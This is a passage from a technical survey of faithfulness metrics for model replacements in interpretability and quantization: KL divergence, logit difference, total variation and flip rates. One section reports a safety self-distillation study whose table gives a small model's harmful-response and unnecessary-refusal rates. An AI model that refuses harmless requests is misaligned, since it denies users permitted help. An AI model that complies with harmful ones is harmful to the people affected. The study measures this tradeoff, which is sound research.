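One objection is that a measure becomes less informative once it is also the training target. Braun and colleagues reply that explanations should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it is right to train for this. They are more concerned that the SAE might produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. This may have happened with their end-to-end SAEs, which reproduced the activations at later layers much worse than ordinary SAEs did. Adding a penalty for errors at later layers largely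 fixed the problem while keeping most of the gain in sparsity.

End-to-end features were not clearly better than ordinary ones. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along individual feature directions, the end-to-end features did not change the output more. They also lengthened the SAEs' errors. With end-to-end SAEs, KL stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Apparently, KL training had moved the errors into directions where they have little effect on GPT-2's output, but only up to a certain size.

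Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that training on KL only at the end gives most of the benefit. He trained SAEs normally, then added KL to the objective for the last 25 million tokens, a small share of a typical run. This cut the gap in cross-entropy between the replaced model and the original by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels in about half the time, but did worse when the SAE could use only 20 features per token.

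Other corrections, such as a small trained linear map after the SAE, gave similar gains, but combining them with the KL fine-tune added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that any of these methods can remove. If so, a lower KL after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean the SAE has found better features.

Results on SAEBench, which tests how useful the features are for several tasks, were mixed. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs made it easier to find a given concept in a single feature and to change one fact about something, such as a city, without changing others, but harder to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. Scores for SAEs with a fixed number of active features changed less, and some moved in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests, despite having a similar cross-entropy. Karvonen notes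 that these tests favor cleanly separated features, while the model's own representations may be more tangled, so a lower score does not prove that an SAE is less faithful.

When researchers replace many layers, they can also check whether the intermediate computation matches the original's. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds training runs that switch between the target model and its replacement partway through the layers, and penalizes KL in those runs too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which trains transcoders on KL as a comparison for its own method, evaluates them in three settings. In the first, each transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the second, it receives activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders. In the third, it is the only replacement in the model. A substitute that exactly reproduced each block would give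 similar KL in all three settings, so a low KL in only one is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### When the original is nearly certain

The same change in logits can produce very different KL values, depending on how confident the original is. Suppose there are only two tokens and the replacement lowers the logit of the likelier one by 2. If the original gave each token 0.5, forward KL is 0.43 nats. If it gave the likelier token 0.99, forward KL is 0.042, and at 0.9999 it is 0.0004. But KL is large when the drop is big enough to overturn a confident prediction. At 0.9999, lowering the logit by 12 gives 2.8 nats. An average over a text therefore depends partly on how many near-certain tokens the text contains.

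Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a related problem when testing whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They prevented the answer from drawing directly on the prompt and measured how far its distribution moved. For a model trained to repair code, whose answers had become nearly certain, this KL depended strongly on the entropy of the answers but did not consistently rise or fall as entropy increased. A measure based on gradients changed much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues still consider KL useful when someone can query a model but not access its weights.

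They also found a KL measure that ranked two models in the wrong order, which they treat as a separate problem. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Yet hiding the written reasoning changed Qwen's answers less, so by the KL measure its reasoning would matter less to its answers. Comparing KL values between models is therefore riskier than comparing substitutes for the same model.

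Software can also compute very small KL values inaccurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tests the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and finds it least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. In one 16-bit format, the reported KL for an 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58% of the true value, depending on how many rows the program processed at once. In a comparison of two ways of running the same model, the function was off by more than 600%, while a calculation directly from the logits stayed within 0.05%. In one setup, such errors led to four wrong layers being kept at higher precision, which raised the true KL of the resulting model by 9.8%.

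### Which direction to use

Forward KL is the usual choice for evaluation. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which trains SAEs on a model of patients' disease histories, uses it as the main measure of how well the SAEs preserve the model's predictions, because forward KL treats the original model as the reference. The direction is less clear in other papers. Braun et al. and Karvonen write the replaced model first in their training formulas, while *Transcoder Adapters* puts the target model first. Unless a paper states its convention, a reader has to check the code to see which direction it used.

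For training, the direction matters most when the substitute can't match the original, because it determines which errors remain. *TempQuant* (2026), which adjusts the sampling temperature of quantized models, finds that the measures differ mainly on tokens where the most probable choice has changed. In these cases, the original's most probable token has lost probability, so forward KL rises sharply and favors a higher temperature, which raises that token's probability. *Right On Q* (2026) instead mixes the two directions separately for each token, according to the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Where the quantized model severely underestimates a token's probability, this mix corrects it almost as strongly as forward KL does.

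Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested how the choice affects refusals. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests or, for harmless ones, to help. They trained the model to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the instruction, using text that the model itself generated. For Qwen3-0.6B, the results were:

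| Training measure | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.90% | 1.70% |
| Forward KL | 11.83% | 10.25% |
| Reverse KL | 13.55% | 8.49% |
| Equal mix of both | 15.42% | 6.41% |

Forward KL gave the fewest harmful responses but the most unnecessary refusals. Fu and colleagues explain that forward KL pushes the model to cover everything the teacher does, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on fewer behaviors. This doesn't fully explain the table, because an equal mix of the two gave the most harmful responses and the fewest unnecessary refusals, when it should have fallen between them. The differences are only a few percentage points and come from one small model and one random seed. They show that the choice of divergence can shift the balance between harmful responses and unnecessary refusals, but not that forward KL is generally safer.

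The direction also affects how much new compliance it takes to change the ranking of finished replacements. Suppose replacement B kept moving probability from refusing to complying while A stayed the same. A would become closer to the original under reverse KL once B complied about 23 times in a thousand, barely more than the 21 in the example. Under forward KL, B would have to comply about 43 times in a thousand.

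## Measuring one chosen contrast: logit difference in patching

A circuit usually explains one task, and many researchers think they should judge it only on that task. KL divergence counts every change in the model's predictions, including changes unrelated to the task. Researchers can instead pick two tokens in advance and measure the difference between their logits.

One of the most studied tasks is naming who receives something in a sentence, which researchers call indirect object identification. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model should continue with "Mary". A researcher could simply measure the probability of "Mary", but the usual choice is the logit difference:

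$$\mathrm{LD}=z_{\text{Mary}}-z_{\text{John}}=\ln\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

A logit difference of 3 nats means "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". A component that only detects that a name comes next raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the difference.

To compare circuits, researchers put the result on a scale from the ablated model to the original. With $m$ for the chosen measure, usually the logit difference, normalized faithfulness is

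$$f=\frac{m(\text{replaced})-m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{original})-m(\text{ablated})}$$

where "ablated" means that the test has ablated every component, including the circuit. If the original's logit difference is 4, the ablated model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, then $f$ is 0.75. A circuit that prefers "Mary" more strongly than the original does scores above 1.

### Why not use probability?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of measure can change where a model seems to recall a fact. They took prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", replaced the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum, and ran GPT-2 XL on the altered prompts. They then restored MLP activations from the original prompt, five layers at a time, and measured how far each patch brought back the answer "Paris".

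Earlier work had suggested that the model recalls such facts at the last token of the subject's name. Patches there had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at the middle tokens of the name when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of swapping in another landmark, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens mattered more by logit difference.

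Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference fits how a transformer works better than probability does, because each component's contribution to the residual stream shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. A component that always adds 1 nat in favor of "Mary" gets about the same score whatever else the researcher has patched, but its effect on probability depends on how likely "Mary" already was.

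Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that push the right answer down. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that push it down in the naming task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by changing the repeated name, which cut the average probability of the original answer to 0.03. Restoring one of these heads could then lower it by at most another 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected both using logit difference. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

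Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the results conflict. They recommend KL divergence for comparing the model's whole output instead of its performance on one task.

### Someone has to choose the contrast

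In the refusal example, the obvious contrast is between refusing and complying. A different choice reverses the result:

| Logit difference | Original | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse minus comply | 6.80 | 6.68 | 3.74 |
| Refuse minus hedge | 2.31 | 1.44 | 2.29 |

B was closer to the original by KL divergence in both directions. The first contrast shows B as the damaged model, but only because someone chose beforehand to measure compliance. If they had chosen hedging, they would have seen almost no change in B.

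A logit difference also stays the same when both tokens become less likely together. If a third replacement halved the probabilities of refusing and complying and moved the rest to hedging, refuse-minus-comply would still be 6.80, although the model would start only half as many replies with a refusal. (Some proper scoring rules can emphasize a named outcome without ignoring the others.)

In patching experiments, logit difference can also make damage look like recovery. The corrupted prompt usually makes the model favor the wrong answer, so a patch that breaks the model brings the two answers' logits closer together. Suppose the logit difference is +5 on the original prompt and −5 on the corrupted one. A patch that gives both answers equal logits scores 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking whether the right answer became more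 likely or the wrong one less likely.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem with whole circuits. A circuit can reach a score of 1 with only half the components that help, if it also leaves out the ones that hurt. KL divergence penalizes a change in either direction, but it also picks up variation that researchers may not care about. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem unsolved.

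### Overshoot on one prompt can cancel undershoot on another

Suppose the original model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit has 6 on one and 2 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, so it matches the original on average even though it is off by 2 on each prompt.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports large differences of this kind in the best-known circuit for the naming task. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single prompts, and ask researchers to test the worst case too.

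The result also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. For example, suppose the original's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4.0 and 0.9. Dividing the circuit's average by the original's gives 120%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 500%, because the second prompt scores 900%. For the naming circuit, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than the method that produced the 87%.

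Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are largely benign. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to compromise between prompts, and the scores still varied greatly. On one prompt, the circuit's error was about 20 times the size of the effect it was supposed to reproduce. The worst scores tended to come from prompts where the original model's own effect was close to zero. Without the division, the error on such prompts was usually smaller than elsewhere. (They used differences in probability, but dividing by a small logit difference causes the same problem.)

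This is a good explanation of the scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and a reason to average before dividing, which gives prompts with small effects little weight. But averaging first doesn't stop errors from canceling. In the example with differences of 6 and 2, the denominator is 4 on both prompts, yet the circuit is off by 2 nats on each. Averaging the absolute errors would show this.

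### The ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues also changed how they ablated the rest of the model while keeping the naming circuit fixed. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The score fell when they overwrote activations with values from another prompt instead of an average over prompts, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only where the circuit's description called for it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections at particular positions, and the test that best fits this description gave a median score well above 100%.

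A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single ablation is correct. The model computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and one of its attention heads depends on each token's position. Overwriting the connection that carries this information with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Overwriting it with zeros removes the information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under the first method.

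The same choice arises in the naming task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given.

The choice of ablation can change a score drastically. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) found circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions by replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with those from a second prompt. When the test used average activations instead, accuracy fell to zero for circuits in two models but was still 92% in a third. A score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the researcher also states the ablation.

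Ablation can also distort the circuit itself, because the remaining components receive altered inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls this context distortion. The paper compares circuits of equal size on held-out behavior and counts a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaves worse.

### What researchers report now

Logit difference is still the standard for comparing circuit-finding methods. Mueller and colleagues use it in MIB, noting that no choice of measure is perfect and that the measure helps define the task. They test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot normalized faithfulness against size. They then calculate two scores:

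$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they overshoot the original model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalizes both overshoot and undershoot, so the best score is zero.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition for such methods, keeps both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD for Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports CMD only in an appendix, on the grounds that it rewards methods for finding components that hurt performance.

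That objection makes sense for someone looking for the components that help. For someone asking whether a replacement preserves behavior, CMD is the better choice, because a model that prefers "Mary" more strongly than before has also changed. But if $f$ is already an average over prompts, changes in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel before CMD takes the absolute value.

The benchmark's scores also depend on the ablation used to find the circuit. On the naming task in GPT-2, one method had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched for circuits using activations from a contrasting prompt, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark tests every circuit with contrasting prompts.

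Practice is more mixed outside the benchmark. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses logit difference to rank connections for most tasks, but scores the finished circuits by KL divergence, rescaled so that the empty circuit gets 0 and a perfect match gets 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) searches for circuits with logit difference on two of its three tasks, then evaluates them by KL divergence and the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

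Méloux and colleagues also found that very different circuits can get nearly the same score. In one task, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of seven search settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave circuits that changed 19% or 20% of the answers, yet two of those circuits shared fewer than 10% of their combined connections.

Small differences in score may also be due to chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how large such differences can be by repeatedly drawing two random resamples of the same 200 test prompts and comparing one circuit's scores on them. It takes the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.

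Senthil Kumar reports three measures side by side. The method removes connections and trains a small add-on to the model, so that what remains still reproduces the original's predictions. These are some of the results for the naming task:

| Model | Same answer as the original | KL from the original (nats) | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99% | 0.217 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 0.067 | 0.58 |
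| Gemma-3-1B | 99% | 0.118 | 1.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99% | 0.072 | 0.91 |

The Llama-3.2-3B circuit has the lowest KL of the four but recovers the least of the logit difference, while the Llama-3.2-1B circuit has the highest KL and recovers the most. KL values from different models are hard to compare, but the two measures can easily conflict within one model too. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, and the logit difference is 5 in the original model and 0 in the ablated one. A circuit that recovers 58% of the difference lowers the probability of "Mary" from 99.3% to 94.8%, which gives a KL of only 0.03 nats. A circuit can also preserve the contrast between the names while changing the probabilities of many other tokens, which raises KL.

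Across all 32 combinations of task and model, the median recovery was 0.95, but values ranged from 0.53 to 1.25. Two of the four tasks used the right answer's logit instead of a logit difference. Senthil Kumar attributes the values above 1 to the ablation, which can remove pathways that favor a wrong answer.

Another problem is that the logit difference is usually the correct answer's logit minus an incorrect answer's, even when the original model gets the prompt wrong. A circuit that corrects such a mistake has a higher logit difference, which can offset decreases on other prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead compares the answers that the circuit and the original model choose from a fixed list, whether or not the original's answer is correct.

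## Counting changed decisions: total variation and flips

A logit difference covers only the two tokens that someone chose in advance. Total variation, or TV, covers every token, and it adds up differences in probability instead of log-ratios:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

TV is 0 when the two models agree exactly and 1 when no token is possible under both. The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the tokens that lose it and once for the tokens that gain it. Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change TV. In the refusal example, replacement A moves 0.10 of the probability from refusing to hedging, so its TV is 0.10. Replacement B moves 0.02 from refusing to complying, so its TV is 0.02.

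### Three ways to read TV

TV is the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, such as all those that begin a refusal. The set of all tokens whose probability rose has this largest change, since adding a token whose probability fell would offset some of the gain. If TV is 0.02, no set of tokens has become more than 2 percentage points more or less likely.

Grouping tokens can hide changes within a group. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026) proves that merging tokens never raises TV, because gains and losses inside a merged group cancel. The refusal example merges thousands of tokens into four kinds, so the TV over a real vocabulary could be higher than 0.10 or 0.02. A replacement that began its refusals with "Sorry" instead of "I" would have a high TV over the vocabulary but a TV of zero over the four kinds.

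TV is also the smallest possible rate at which tokens sampled from the two models disagree, if we can link their random draws in any way that preserves each model's own probabilities. The original and A can then both refuse with probability 0.800, both hedge with 0.089, both comply with 0.001 and both do something else with 0.010. They agree with total probability 0.900, and in the remaining 0.100 the original refuses while A hedges. Independent samples disagree far more often. Even two samples from the original would differ 18% of the time, so a count of disagreements between independent samples would show the same 18% for a perfect copy.

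Speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster, puts this linking into practice. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them all in one pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, gave a rule for accepting drafts that leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. With $p$ for the large model and $q$ for the small one, the program keeps a drafted token $i$ if $q_i \le p_i$. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability $p_i/q_i$. After a rejection, it draws a new token from those that the small model underrates, in proportion to $p-q$. The chance of accepting a draft is

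$$\sum_i q_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)=\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i)=1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

If B drafted for the original, the program would accept 98% of its first tokens. It would reject 20 of every 21 drafted tokens that begin to comply and replace each with a refusal. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that no other rule can accept single drafted tokens more often. This is because TV is the smallest possible rate of disagreement.

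### The acceptance rate as a standard for compression

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use the same quantity to judge quantized models. Their "expected acceptance rate" is $1-\mathrm{TV}$ averaged over positions, calculated from the original model's ten most probable tokens. They prefer it to KL because KL has no upper limit and is hard to interpret. Pinsker's inequality converts KL into a limit on TV, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but the limit is loose. One of their quantized models had a KL of 0.004 nats, which allows a TV of up to 0.045, but its actual TV was about 0.006.

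Helcig and colleagues call a compressed model "task-lossless" if it keeps at least 99% of the original's benchmark accuracy, and "distribution-lossless" if its acceptance rate is at least 0.99 (relaxed to 0.985 for some models). Across four models, their method was task-lossless at 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight but needed 5.0 to 6.6 bits to be distribution-lossless. At 4 bits, two other methods kept 99.9% and 99.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy, but their acceptance rates were only 0.954 and 0.962.

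The stricter standard made a practical difference in at least one case. On school mathematics problems, the task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, so it takes more compute to run. The distribution-lossless version generated no more than the original.

An acceptance rate of 0.99 still allows long texts to diverge. If the models disagreed independently at 1% of positions, fewer than 1% of 500-token replies would match throughout, even with sampling linked to make the models agree as often as possible. Many of the differences may be trivial, though. When Helcig and colleagues ran the distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B on the original model's replies to 15 prompts, its most probable token differed from the original's at 1.9% of positions, mostly in synonyms and punctuation.

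### Equal accuracy, different answers

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and the flip rate is the share of positions where that token changes. In speculative decoding, the flip rate directly determines acceptance, because a greedy program keeps a drafted token only if it is the large model's first choice, as *TVP* (2026) describes.

The term "flips" comes from work on multiple-choice tests. Researchers usually judged compressed models by whether their accuracy had fallen, which can miss many changed answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Their count excludes switches from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised it by a further 43% on MMLU, a broad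 multiple-choice exam.

A damaged model can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils because its wrong answers change more easily than its right ones. A small disturbance can change an answer only if the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, is small, and models have smaller margins on questions they get wrong. Llama2-70b's margin on MMLU averaged 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. With four options, somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, so the corrections can roughly balance the losses.

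Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied a reward model, which scores candidate replies so that a program can pick the better one. Four-bit quantization lowered its accuracy only from 88.41% to 88.38% but changed 119 of its 2,985 choices, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The changes do not always balance. In a smaller reward model, a different four-bit format made 265 correct choices wrong and corrected 101, so accuracy dropped by 5.5 points.

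Both groups stress that flips can be harmless. Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. Depending on the model and format, quantization changed the chosen solution on 15% to 66% of problems but changed the final answer on only 3% to 10%, because many solutions reach the same answer.

Dutta and colleagues propose reporting KL alongside flips. On MMLU, the two metrics ranked compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981. This suggests that a reader could use a published KL value to work out how many decisions changed.

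### From a divergence to a flip rate

Felicio measured how well that conversion works. The 802 altered copies came from nine kinds of change, including quantization, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. The 19 original models had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Felicio ran each copy with teacher forcing on one or more of five text collections and recorded its flip rate, TV and forward KL.

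The ratio of the flip rate to average TV had a median of 1.05 across the copies and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. So at an average TV of 0.02, the most probable token changes at about 2% of positions. This conversion does not need to be fitted to the model or the text.

KL needs a square root and a conversion factor:

$$\text{flip rate}\approx\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The square root arises because a small KL grows with the square of the logit changes, while flips grow in proportion to them. Doubling every logit change doubles the shift in the gap between the top two tokens, and so roughly doubles the number of positions where the gap closes. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the flips. Felicio found this in Gemma-3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit storage, where KL fell to 29–57% of its level under ordinary quantization, but the flip rate fell only to 55–77%.

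The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across combinations of model and text, so a KL of 0.01 nats could correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipping. The relation holds only from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats. Above that, the square root increasingly underestimates flips. With weights stored in 2 bits, KL reached 8 to 18 nats and nearly every token flipped, but the number of flips per unit of TV stayed within 25% of its usual value.

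Picking the most probable token involves no sampling, so the link between TV and sampling does not explain Felicio's ratio near 1. A simplified case suggests where the ratio comes from. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and the replacement shifts the gap between their logits by a small amount $\Delta$, up or down equally often. Suppose also that the gaps are spread evenly, with a share $\rho$ of positions per nat. The gap is then smaller than $\Delta$ at a share $\rho\Delta$ of positions, where a shift that narrows it changes the top token. Only half of the shifts narrow the gap, so the flip rate is $\rho\Delta/2$.

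At a position with gap $g$, TV is about $s(g)\Delta$, where $s(g)$ is the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Adding this up over all gaps gives

$$\rho\Delta\int_0^\infty s(g)\,dg=\frac{\rho\Delta}{2}$$

which is the same as the flip rate. Real models depart from this case in two ways. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects nearly cancel, because text with many plausible next tokens increases both.

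### Why an average KL misleads

The conversion factor for KL varies so much mainly because the square root is taken after averaging KL over a text. For example, two texts can have the same average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every position has a KL of 0.01. In the second, one position in 25 has a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero.

1. The root of the average is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ for both texts, so a single conversion factor predicts the same flip rate for both.
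2. Flips happen at individual positions, so the root has to be taken there first. It is 0.1 at every position of the first text. In the second, it is 0.5 at one position in 25 and 0 elsewhere, which averages 0.02.
3. At a single position, TV is typically about 0.47 times the root of KL. The average TV is therefore about 0.047 for the first text and 0.009 for the second.
4. With about one flip per unit of TV, nearly 5% of tokens flip in the first text and about 1% in the second.

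Concentrating the same total KL on fewer positions thus produces fewer flips. Felicio writes the conversion factor as an exact product:

$$\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}=\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}\times\frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}\times\frac{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}$$

where a bar means an average over positions. The last fraction is 1 when every position has the same KL and falls as KL becomes concentrated. It is 1 for the first text above and 0.2 for the second. In Felicio's data it was typically 0.38 on solutions to school mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, and 0.75 on natural text. It accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor, measured on a logarithmic scale.

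To see how often this would mislead someone, Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The table gives the share of pairs in which the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence.

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

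KL is therefore safe for ranking substitutes on one model and one text, which is how most SAE and compression papers use it. Comparing KL values from two papers can be misleading. Averaging the square root of KL at each position would avoid most of this problem, but papers rarely report that average. Counting the flips is better for anyone who can run both models, and it takes no more work than calculating a divergence.

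Felicio also tested the conversion in speculative decoding with vLLM, a widely used serving program. TV measured by teacher forcing predicted how many drafts vLLM would accept under greedy decoding, with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18% to 22% on code.

### When a flip is impossible

Felicio proves that the top token can change only if TV is at least half the original's margin. Let $i$ be the original's most probable token and $j$ the replaced model's. Since $q_j\ge q_i$,

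$$p_i-p_j\le(p_i-q_i)+(q_j-p_j)$$

The first bracket is how much probability $i$ lost, and the second is how much $j$ gained. Neither can exceed TV, so $p_i-p_j\le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$. The original top token's margin over the second choice is at most $p_i-p_j$, so changing the top token requires a TV of at least half that margin. In the refusal example the margin is $0.900-0.089=0.811$, so no replacement with a TV below about 0.41 can change the top token.

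For a whole text, the same argument limits the flip rate. If $F(h)$ is the share of positions where the original's margin is below some chosen value $h$, then

$$\text{flip rate}\le F(h)+\frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h}$$

If 5% of positions have margins below 0.2 and the average TV is 0.01, at most 15% of tokens can flip. The copies in the study typically had only 16% as many flips as this limit allows. The proof can rule out a flip at one position, but it doesn't explain why the ratio of flips to TV is close to 1.

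### Where the ratio fails

Felicio tested the ratio of flips to TV again on three models outside the main study, after fixing the criteria in advance. One of them, Mistral-Nemo, had a median of 0.91 flips per unit of TV on code. This is a small error compared with the fourfold range for KL.

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found much larger departures in a different kind of model, a small network that reads a question and picks one of several named options. When they rounded its weights, the ratio on questions like those in its training was 0.92 flips per unit of TV, close to Felicio's figure. On unfamiliar questions it was 1.83, probably because the model was often close to a tie on them. When they removed layers, the ratio on familiar questions fell to 0.07. Without its top eight layers, the model gave its first choice an average probability of 36% instead of 94%, but only 2.5%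 of its decisions changed. Removing those layers would hardly affect a program that always takes the first choice, but would greatly change the behavior of one that samples from the model's probabilities.

TV and the flip rate can also differ because they are computed on different outputs. Qamar and colleagues report a quantized model with a TV of 0.56 that flipped 4.84% of its answers and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. They measured TV over the full vocabulary for the first token after the prompt, but determined the answers by comparing the probabilities of complete options. Much of the 0.56 may be probability that moved between tokens that did not affect which option won.

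The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the nine kinds of change Felicio tested involved the replacements used in interpretability, such as an SAE, a transcoder or a circuit. Felicio also did not test fine-tuning or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). The explanation for the ratio assumes that a replacement disturbs the logits much as random noise would. Removing layers departs from this somewhat, and an SAE might too, so researchers should check the ratio before relying on it for interpretability replacements.

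### Which decisions changed

Two replacements with the same flip rate can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on mathematics problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input usually is, raised it by 4.8 points. Most tokens in a worked solution can change without affecting the answer, but a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

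TV also doesn't depend on which tokens gain probability. In the refusal example, B's TV is 0.02 and A's is 0.10, so anyone choosing by TV would pick B. The flip rate wouldn't count against B either, since neither replacement changes the top token. Yet B raises the probability of complying from 0.001 to 0.021, a factor of 21, which adds no more to TV than a rise from 0.500 to 0.520. B's acceptance rate at this position is 0.98, close to the 0.99 standard, and because that standard applies to an average over many positions, B could easily meet it overall. The extra compliance appears only when the program samples, since under greedy decoding B would still open its reply with a refusal every time.

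## Scoring the replaced model as a forecaster

One way to choose among these measures is to treat the replaced model as a forecaster that predicts what the original will do next. Meteorologists have long graded probability forecasts, a practice they call forecast verification, and they have no single best score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that sound scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the score has to suit the use.

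### What is the forecast for?

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency means it matches what the forecaster believes, quality means it matches what happens, and value means it helps someone make a better decision.

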